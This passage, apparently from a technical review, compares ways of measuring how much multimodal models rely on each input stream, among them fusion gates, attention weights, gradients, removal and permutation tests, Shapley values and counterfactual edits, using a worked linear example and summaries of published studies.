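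The average gates in that task were 0.34 for B and 0.16 for C, even though the two inputs have interchangeable roles. The model may have come to use B more, much as a model given two copies of the same information can come to rely on either one. But B's higher average does not mean that it was the more informative input. In this experiment, the change in the gates when an input goes wrong is much easier to interpret than their average.

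A third test concerns a missing input. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts a speaker's sentiment from text, sound and video. The model keeps audio and video in separate pathways until near the end, although both pathways can use the text. The gates control how much each pathway takes in from its own encoder. The visual gates therefore multiply features that come only from the video, which avoids much of the mixing problem.

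Removing the video from the test clips of a Chinese dataset caused the visual gates to close and the audio gates to open, especially in the earlier fusion layers. The paper plots these changes but doesn't state their sizes. It makes sense that the visual gates closed, because after the first fusion layer, each one depends on what its pathway has already taken in from the video.

According to the paper's equations, removing the video should leave the audio gates unchanged, because they depend only on the audio pathway, which can read text and audio but never video. Yet the audio gates opened. The software may pass information between pathways in a way the equations rule out, or the plot may show the audio gates relative to the others. Until this is explained, the experiment is better evidence that gates close when an input is missing than that they shift reliance to another input.

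Removing the gates that control what the pathways take in from the encoders lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.32 points on the Chinese dataset and 0.29 on an English one. Filippakopoulos and colleagues leave open how the gates behave when the streams conflict, for example when someone says something kind in an angry voice. Conflicting streams would be a harder test than removing an input entirely.

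### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector. In an attention layer, each token's vector is updated with a weighted sum over other tokens:

update = *α*₁ f(*x*₁) + *α*₂ f(*x*₂) + …

Here *x* is a token's current vector, f is a learned linear transformation, and the attention weights *α* are positive and add up to 1. The formula has the same form as the one for a gated fusion layer, so *α* alone can be a misleading measure of reliance in the same way.

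Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, ‖*α* f(*x*)‖, where *α* is the attention weight and f(*x*) is the transformed vector. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 has a weighted vector of length 0.4. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 5 has a weighted vector of length 1, so it contributes more despite having a quarter of the weight.

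Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT, a widely used language model, gives a lot of attention to the markers that separate sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of these markers are short, so the markers contribute little to the update despite that attention. In a translation model, the vector lengths were also better than the attention weights at identifying which words in the two languages correspond.

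To compare whole streams, one should add the weighted vectors of all the image tokens before measuring the length, because these vectors can cancel each other out, as features within a weight block can. The combined length still describes only one attention layer and doesn't show whether later layers use the information. In a deep layer, the vector at an image token's position may also contain a good deal of information from the text.

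### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks on text. They first compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed, and generally found weak agreement. Then they kept the rest of a trained network fixed, searched for different attention weights that would give nearly the same output, and often found ones that emphasised quite different words. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be treated as the reason for it.

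Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. The weights therefore can't be set freely for each text, and a fair alternative should come from a whole trained model. They were able, to some extent, to train models that gave similar predictions with different attention weights, but this was harder than changing the weights one text at a time.

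They also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones did, so they seem to carry information about which words matter. On some datasets, however, replacing attention with equal weights and retraining hardly affected accuracy, so attention can't explain much about those tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one plausible explanation without being the only one. That is a weak guarantee for someone checking whether a model relies on an input. A hospital, for example, needs to know what happens to the model's output when the blood results are wrong, and a plausible explanation in which the X-ray matters doesn't establish that.

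Mixing probably explains some of Jain and Wallace's results as well. A recurrent network's vector for one word already contains information about the words around it. If several vectors contain much the same information, moving attention between them barely changes the output, just as moving weight between two identical streams has no effect. The attention weights are then a poor guide to which of the original words the network relies on, even if it uses the vectors that get the most weight.

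### Text and image tokens in language models

Multimodal language models put image and text tokens into one sequence and combine them through attention. *When Language Overrules* (2025) investigates "text dominance", their tendency to depend on text and underuse other inputs. One of its measures is the average attention per text token divided by the average attention per non-text token. For LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, the ratio was 10.23. The paper attributes this partly to large numbers of redundant image tokens, and compressing them reduced the ratio to 0.86.

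The ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token can change greatly while the image's total share of attention barely changes. Suppose a prompt has 50 text tokens and 576 image tokens. With a ratio of 10.23, the image gets 53% of the attention. If compression leaves 58 image tokens and the ratio falls to 0.86, the image gets 57%. Neither the ratio nor the share measures how much the answer depends on the image, because measuring that requires changing or removing the image.

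In *attention knockout*, researchers block certain tokens from attending to others in chosen layers and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method to models from the LLaVA family. In the lower and middle layers, information moved from the image to the question tokens. In the higher layers, it moved from the question to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

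The attention from the last position to the image tokens therefore understates the image's influence, much of which arrives through tokens that count as text. In the film-genre model, the mixing probably went the other way, with text passing through the image stream.

Knocking out attention to the image also increases the weights on everything else, because the attention weights still have to add up to 1. If the image had 40% of the attention, the remaining weights all grow by two-thirds. A change in the answer can then come from the missing image or from the extra weight on the text, and a model that was never trained on such a combination may respond badly to either.

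## How weights compare with contribution, removal and Shapley methods

Researchers can also judge reliance by splitting a model's output between its streams, by changing an input and measuring the effect, or by training new models on fewer streams. These methods can disagree about the same model, often because they measure different kinds of reliance. The example used earlier to explain feature scale makes the disagreements easy to see:

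*z* = 2*a* + 0.5*v*,

where the audio feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the video feature has a standard deviation of 4. Unless stated otherwise, suppose that the two features are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions.

### Splitting the logit

The cheapest alternative to reading weights is to compare the spreads of the streams' logit contributions across a dataset. Here the standard deviations are 1 for audio and 2 for video. Since the variances of independent contributions add up, many researchers would report shares of the variance instead. The total is 1 + 4 = 5, so audio's share is 20%, compared with 80% by weight. (Its share of the summed standard deviations is 33%, so a report should say which it uses.)

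If the streams are correlated, they share some of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of *z* is 1 + 4 + 2 × (0.5 × 1 × 2) = 7, of which 2 is shared. The covariance of each stream's contribution with *z* equals the stream's own variance plus half of the shared part. Audio gets 2 and video gets 5, so audio's share is 2/7, or about 29%. Splitting the shared part equally is a convention, since nothing in the model determines how to divide it.

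Averages over a dataset can be misleading about a single prediction. Video contributes more overall, but audio contributes more in about 30% of clips. In a clip with *a* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, for example, audio adds 2 to the score and video adds 0.25. A doctor who asks why a model flagged a particular patient needs the contributions for that patient.

Layer-wise decomposition extends the split from a linear fusion layer to deeper networks by carrying each stream's part forward separately. This works with ReLU units because an active unit passes its input on unchanged. Take the unit described earlier, which adds an audio signal and a video signal, subtracts 1, and outputs the result or zero, whichever is larger. When both signals are 1, the unit is active and its output of 1 splits into 1 from audio, 1 from video and −1 from the bias. Setting either signal alone to 0 would switch the unit off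 and lower the output from 1 to 0. The two drops add up to 2, which is more than the whole output, so the split describes how the numbers add up for this example but doesn't divide the responsibility for the unit being active.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes. In a linear fusion layer, each feature's gradient is its weight, as Wilming and colleagues point out for linear models in general. The gradients in the example are 2 and 0.5, so audio again gets 80%. Rescaling either feature changes these shares.

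Gradients for the raw inputs avoid part of this problem. Two networks that compute the same function have the same raw-input gradients, no matter how their internal features are scaled. But these gradients depend on the units of the raw data, such as whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. They also describe only the effect of very small input changes. If both signals entering the ReLU unit are 0, both gradients are 0, although raising both signals to 1 would switch the unit on.

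In a linear layer, multiplying each gradient by its feature gives that feature's contribution to the logit, which removes the scale problem. In a deep network, the product only approximates the contribution, and the approximation can be poor. Computing the gradients takes only one backward pass per example.

### Removing or replacing a stream

Replacing one stream with a reference input and rerunning the model tests output or performance reliance more directly. This takes one extra run over the data per stream and doesn't require access to the weights.

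The result depends on the reference input but not on the scale of the features. Suppose the video feature averages 10 instead of zero, with the same standard deviation of 4. Replacing it with its average still changes *z* by a mean square of 4. Replacing it with zero changes *z* by a mean square of 5² + 4 = 29, which reduces audio's share from 20% to 1/30, or about 3%. The share falls because zero is now an unusual value for the video feature, even though the feature varies no more than before. An average can also be an unusual input. For example, the average of many X-rays is a blur that no scanner would produce.

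Permuting a stream means shuffling it across examples, so every replacement is real data. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the *perceptual score*, a method from 2021, as the change in performance after this shuffling. In the running example, the mean squared change in *z* is 2 for audio and 8 for video, which again gives audio 20%. If the correct label is the sign of *z*, permuting the audio lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and permuting the video lowers it by 44.

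The replacement may be realistic by itself but conflict with the other streams, as when a child's medical history accompanies an adult's X-ray. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) create such conflicts on purpose in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*. Each of their examples starts with video, sound and text that all present the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replace one or more streams with material about something else and ask a question, such as how many strings a guitar has.

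In ordinary data, a model may lose more accuracy without text simply because the text contains more information. To address this confound, Al Nazi and colleagues checked that people could identify the subject in their benchmark from any one stream about equally often (93% to 95% of the time). Across ten models, replacing the text still lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for video and almost nothing for sound. This is good evidence that the models follow text more readily when the streams conflict. It is weaker evidence that the preference is irrational, because streams that people recognise equally well may not be equally clear to the models, and a model that often misidentifies sounds would be right to give them less weight.

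Removing a stream altogether raises a different problem because the model may never have learned to work without it. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) studied six speech-recognition systems that use both sound and lip movements. With clear sound, removing the video hardly changed the error rate, whereas removing the sound multiplied it by ten to a hundred or more in most systems. The four systems trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely without sound. The two that had also been trained on video alone did better. The damage from removing sound therefore depends partly on whether a system was trained to work without it, as well as on how much it uses sound when both streams are present.

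Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Lluna*, found that when some inputs were missing, combining several single-stream models sometimes gave a less accurate prediction than a single model whose own input was intact. Some of the accuracy lost in a removal test can therefore come from the fusion mechanism handling the missing input badly.

Zeroing and permuting both assign importance to suppressors, which is correct for performance reliance. Permutation at least avoids ranking a suppressor above an informative input, which can happen with weights. The formulas that Wilming and colleagues derive for one input of each kind imply that permuting the informative input always increases the squared error more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the informative input and 0.5 in the suppressor, with a correlation of 0.9, the suppressor's weight is 3.6 times the informative input's, but permuting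 it increases the squared error by less than half as much.

Redundancy is a harder problem for any method that removes one stream at a time. If a model outputs 1 whenever at least one stream shows a dog, and both do, removing either one leaves the output at 1. A researcher who ran only those two tests would wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither stream.

### Shapley values for whole streams

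Shapley values address this by testing each stream both with and without the others. With two streams, audio's Shapley value is the average of two changes: the effect of adding the real audio when the video is a reference input, and the effect of adding it when the video is real. If *a*° and *v*° are the reference inputs and *f* is the model's output, then

audio's value = ½[*f*(*a*, *v*°) − *f*(*a*°, *v*°)] + ½[*f*(*a*, *v*) − *f*(*a*°, *v*)].

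The Shapley values for audio and video always add up to the difference between the real output and the output with references in place of both inputs. For a linear fusion layer, these values equal the logit contributions measured from the references, so the extra runs are unnecessary.

A single value per stream can't show whether either stream is enough on its own or the model needs both. For example, one model might detect a dog if either stream shows one, while another requires both streams to show it. In the table, both streams show a dog, and neither reference input does.

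| Rule | Output lost without audio | Output lost without video | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either stream is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both streams are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

The interaction is the output with both streams real, minus the output with only the audio real, minus the output with only the video real, plus the output with neither real. It is negative when the streams duplicate each other and positive when the output depends on having both together. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the streams, which is why both rules give each stream 0.5. Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes the two rules.

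Shapley values can also divide accuracy between the streams. When the label is the sign of *z*, the model in the running example is right 100% of the time with both streams real, 56% with only the audio real, 80% with only the video real, and 50% with both permuted. Audio's Shapley value is about 13 points and video's is about 37, which add up to the model's 50-point advantage over guessing. Permuting only the audio lowers accuracy by 20 points and permuting only the video lowers it by 44, which add up to 64.

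*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for every combination of streams instead of damaging one model's inputs. This avoids mismatched and missing inputs, but it measures how useful a stream is across these models rather than how much any one model relies on it. With two streams, a stream's Shapley value is the average of its informativeness and its replacement value.

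Suppose the label is *z* itself and the features have a correlation of 0.5. The best audio-only model explains 4 of the 7 units of variance, and the best video-only model explains 6.25. Dropping audio therefore reduces the explained variance by 0.75 units, and dropping video reduces it by 3. Audio's Shapley value is ½(4 + 0.75) ≈ 2.4 units, or 34% of the total. This exceeds the 29% from covariance because audio can substitute for much of the video when it is the only input.

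Chandy and colleagues warn that these values can vary considerably between samples when streams are correlated or redundant, so they calculate intervals around the values. They also use the intervals to choose streams, with a guarantee that the choice is nearly as good as the best one. For classification, that guarantee weakens as the streams become more dependent on one another, which is when a developer would most want help choosing. The number of models to train also grows quickly, from 7 for three streams to 1,023 for ten.

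### Adding up scores within a stream

Calculating Shapley values for two or three streams takes little compute with an already trained model, because it needs only four or eight runs per example. Many researchers instead calculate a value for every word, image patch or video frame to see which parts matter, and then have to combine thousands of values into one figure per stream.

MM-SHAP, a method for models of images and text, adds up the absolute values in each stream and divides by the total. Cappellazzo and colleagues use the same formula for speech:

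audio's share = (sum of |values| in audio) / (sum of |values| in audio and video).

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling even when they should, as in the earlier example of two identical video features with weights of 5 and −5. It also makes random estimation errors add up, because negative errors count the same as positive ones.

This may partly explain an odd result in the speech study. With clear sound, video got roughly 27–37% of the credit in most systems, although removing it hardly affected the errors. Redundancy could account for the rest, because Shapley values include combinations in which much of the sound is missing, and lip movements help there even if they add little to a complete recording. The share is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the systems could draw on video, but a poor estimate of the accuracy they would lose without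 it.

The estimates also require many more runs. Cappellazzo and colleagues used 2,000 combinations of features because fewer gave less stable results. They replaced missing features with zeros, which they acknowledge may not exactly match averaging over the values the features could have taken.

Some researchers divide each stream's sum by its number of features so that long inputs don't dominate. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated both the sum and this average for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The table shows their results for VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, using up to 180 frames per video. The model's accuracy with nothing masked was 70%.

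| Input | Share by sum | Share by mean per feature | Accuracy points lost when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 30% | 14% | 26 |
| Question | 14% | 40% | 6 |
| Answer options | 56% | 46% | 48 |

Video contributes twice as much as the question by the sum, but the question contributes almost three times as much as video by the mean. Both can be correct, because the sum compares whole inputs while the mean compares a typical word with a typical frame. The sum is the better measure of reliance on an input, and here it agrees with the order of the accuracy losses. The mean also depends on how finely someone divides the input, so cutting every frame in half would roughly halve the video's mean without changing the model.

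The sum isn't always reliable, though. For another model, LLaVA-Video, it gave the video and the question 15% each on the same dataset. Masking the video lowered accuracy by 26 points, while masking the question raised it by 4 points, or two questions out of 50.

The choice can also affect predictions if a model uses the scores as fusion weights. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) trained seven classifiers to recognise emotions: one each for text, voice and face, one for each pair, and one for all three. For each example, they gave more weight to classifiers with larger Shapley values. The entropy in the table is highest, at 1.946, when all seven classifiers have equal weight.

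| Way of combining a classifier's values | F1 score | Average entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 0.567 | 1.945 |
| Median of absolute values | 0.568 | 1.946 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.596 | 0.391 |

With the sum, the classifier that used all three inputs had the largest weight on every test example. It had 2,048 features, while the face classifier had 512. With the mean, the weights were almost equal. Dividing by hundreds or thousands of features makes the scores tiny, and a softmax turns tiny scores into nearly equal weights unless its temperature is very low, so the equal weights don't show that the classifiers were equally useful.

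The dominance of the three-input classifier is also weak evidence that voice and face matter. In the main experiment, a classifier using text alone had an F1 score of 0.594, compared with 0.602 for one using all three inputs, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. The study compares separate classifiers, so it can't show how much one fused model relies on each stream. It does show that "the Shapley value of a stream" is ambiguous unless we know how the features were combined.

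### Testing for interactions

Additive projection measures how much a model depends on combinations of inputs. Hasić and colleagues cite EMAP, a method from 2020, which approximates a trained model by a sum of separate functions of each stream and checks how well the approximation predicts. For a given clip, the calculation is

(average output with this audio and every video) + (average output with this video and every audio) − (average output over all pairs).

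If accuracy hardly changes, the model's interactions add little to its performance. In the running example, the projection reproduces *z* exactly. In the exclusive-or case, where the label depends on whether two streams differ, every average is zero. The projection is therefore zero for every input, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The method doesn't rank the streams, and it involves many mismatched inputs. With 1,000 clips there are a million pairs. This is practical in a late-fusion model, because each encoder runs once per clip and only the fusion layer processes every pair. If the streams mix earlier, most of the network has to run a million times.

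The measured interaction also depends on which output the researcher uses. Suppose each of two streams adds 2 to the log-odds of a label that starts at 50%. The streams have no interaction in log-odds, but they do in probability. Either stream alone raises the probability from 50% to 88%, an increase of 38 points, while both together raise it to only 98%, an increase of 48 points. The interaction is therefore 48 − 38 − 38 = −28 points. Shapley interactions also depend on the choice of output.

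Information theory can also separate streams from their interactions. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, divide the information that two streams' features carry about a model's output into four parts: information unique to the first stream, information unique to the second, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from both together. Their estimates matched the theory on small synthetic problems such as two copies of a signal, where all the information is redundant, and the exclusive-or case, where it is all synergistic.

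The method runs the model on the data, groups each stream's features and outputs into clusters, and estimates the four parts. It needs access to the model's internal features, but no retraining or altered inputs. Multiplying all of a stream's features by the same number wouldn't change the clusters, so the method avoids the main scale problem.

The single score for each stream is less convincing because it is the stream's share of the unique information, which leaves out the redundant and synergistic parts that the method separates. When the two streams are copies of each other, or are combined by an exclusive-or, neither has any unique information, so the score is zero divided by zero.

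In the running example, an exact calculation of unique information gives audio 0% and video 100%, even though the streams are independent and audio supplies 20% of the variance. This happens because unique information is the least that a stream could add to the other, across all relationships between the two that leave each one's relationship with the output unchanged. When the features and the output are normally distributed, one such relationship makes the weaker stream a noisy copy of the stronger one, so the weaker stream adds nothing.

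Amit and colleagues tested the score on sums of two independent, normally distributed inputs. As expected, each input got about half the credit when the output was *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the second got more when it was *x*₁ + 10*x*₂. But an exact calculation for the equal sum would give zero divided by zero, so the reported split presumably reflects small amounts of unique information that the clustering creates. Both inputs also had the same standard deviation, so the weights would have ranked them correctly too. Inputs with different scales would have been a harder test.

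The tests on damaged inputs raise more doubts. Before any damage, text had 57.4% of the credit and images 42.6%. Adding noise to the images raised their share to 44.9%. When the text was replaced with meaningless filler, it still had 52.3%. If the filler was the same for every example, it carried no information about the output. The text features may have picked up information from the image, or the estimates may have been biased. In either case, the 52.3% share is not good evidence that the model relied on what the text said.

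### Edits that change the decision

Hasić and colleagues try to solve the problem of choosing a reference input by generating one for each example. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, applies to models that classify a pair of an image and a text:

1. Two generative models propose small edits to the image and the text until the classifier changes its decision.
2. The classifier scores the original pair, the edited pair, and the two mixed pairs.
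3. The differences between the four scores give an image effect, a text effect and an interaction.

The score is the log-odds of the original decision. Suppose it is 4 for the original pair, −1 for the edited pair, 2 for the original image with the edited text, and 0 for the edited image with the original text. Restoring only the image adds 3, restoring only the text adds 1, and the interaction is 4 − 2 − 0 + (−1) = 1. The image then accounts for 60% of the total change of 5, and the text and the interaction account for 20% each.

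The edits can show what the model reacted to. In one experiment, a classifier learned the shortcut of calling chest X-rays abnormal when they contained a planted hospital marker. Text received 72% of the credit when the marker was absent, but the image received 78% when it was present, and the edits largely picked out the marker. The test began with only ten cases per group.

The shares still depend on which edit the search finds. If the search changes the decision by editing only the image, the text effect and the interaction are zero by construction, even if a different edit to the text would also have worked. The search also treats text and images differently, because the classifier guides the choice of individual text edits but affects the images only when the method selects among finished or partly finished candidates. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can influence which edits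 the search finds. Each input takes 45–71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method suits audits better than everyday use.

### A comparison with known reliance

Hasić and colleagues also compared methods on classifiers for which they knew which input the model relied on. Each example paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text containing an unrelated number. One classifier predicted the class shown in the image, and the other predicted the number in the text. Because the image and text were independent, a classifier had to rely on the relevant input to be accurate. The two classifiers were right 95.4% and 100% of the time.

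The table shows the average credit that each method gave the relevant input, followed by how often it ranked that input first. Both figures are percentages.

| Method | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 84, 94 | 23, 12 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values for features) | 63, 100 | 48, 40 |
| MM-SHAP | 45, 28 | 65, 97 |
| EAGLE (searches for sufficient and necessary evidence) | 56, 68 | 69, 94 |
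| MultiViz (importance of inputs and interactions) | 52, 57 | 74, 100 |
| InterSHAP (separates streams from interactions) | 91, 100 | 92, 100 |
| Counterfactual attribution | 88, 100 | 89, 100 |

Several methods seem excellent when tested on only one classifier. Gradient × input nearly always identified the image correctly, but it also favoured the image when the classifier needed only text. MM-SHAP did the reverse, favouring text for both classifiers. It is therefore worth testing an attribution method on at least two models that rely on different inputs.

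An eighth method, SHAPE, gives one result for the whole dataset. It attributed 88% of the image classifier's performance to interactions, although that task needed no text. Only InterSHAP and counterfactual attribution were right for every example. The test used 100 examples per classifier, and each task depended entirely on one input, so it can't show whether a reported 70/30 split is accurate when both inputs matter.

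The comparison doesn't include fusion weights, and these classifiers had no suitable ones. Image and text mix inside a language model, so the final layers receive a single vector and have no separate weight block for each input. The synthetic tests of InTense checked weight-based scores against known answers but didn't compare them with removal or Shapley methods. A direct comparison would need late-fusion models whose reliance on each input is known and whose feature scales are deliberately unequal.

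### The methods side by side

The table below gives audio's share for *z* = 2*a* + 0.5*v* under several methods. The label is the sign of *z* in the accuracy rows and *z* itself in the retraining rows.

| Method | Independent streams | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, or gradients at the fusion layer | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of contributions | 33% | 33% |
| Covariance of contributions with the score | 20% | 29% |
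| Mean squared change after permuting | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy lost after permuting | 32% | 32% |
| Shapley values of accuracy, same model | 27% | 29% |
| Variance lost after retraining without the stream | 20% | 20% |
| Shapley values of variance, retrained models | 20% | 34% |
| Unique information, calculated exactly | 0% | 0% |

Only the weights and gradients rank audio above video. They are also the only measures here that would change if someone rescaled the video feature and adjusted its weight to match. The other measures differ because some square the changes, some measure accuracy, and some divide shared information differently.

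The final table summarises the methods for a model with *p* streams and *N* examples. "Feature scale" means rescaling a stream's features and adjusting the weights to keep the model unchanged.

| Method | Quantity measured | Sensitive to feature scale? | Interactions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | Size of the multipliers | Yes | Ignored | Almost none |
| Spread of logit contributions | Output reliance | No | None in a linear fusion layer | One run over the data |
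| Gradients | Response to very small changes | Yes at the fusion layer; raw-input gradients depend on input units | Only their effect near the current input | One backward pass per example |
| Zeroing or averaging a stream | Output or performance reliance, relative to the reference | No, but zero may be an unusual value | Counted in full for every stream involved | *p* extra runs over the data |
| Permuting a stream | Output or performance reliance, relative to other examples | No | Counted in full for every stream involved | *p* extra runs per shuffle |
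| Shapley values, one model | Reliance averaged over combinations of streams | No for whole streams | Split equally, or reported separately | 2^*p* runs per example; often thousands for individual features |
| Shapley values, retrained models | With two streams, the average of informativeness and replacement value | Only if scale affects training | Split equally | Up to 2^*p* trained models |
| Additive projection | Performance that depends on interactions | No | Isolated, but not assigned to streams | *N*² pairs for two streams |
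| Information decomposition | Statistical dependence between features and output | Not if the whole stream has one scaling factor | Estimated, but left out of the stream score | One run, then clustering and optimisation |
| Counterfactual attribution | Output reliance, relative to an edit that changes the decision | No | Reported separately | 45–71 seconds per input in the published test |
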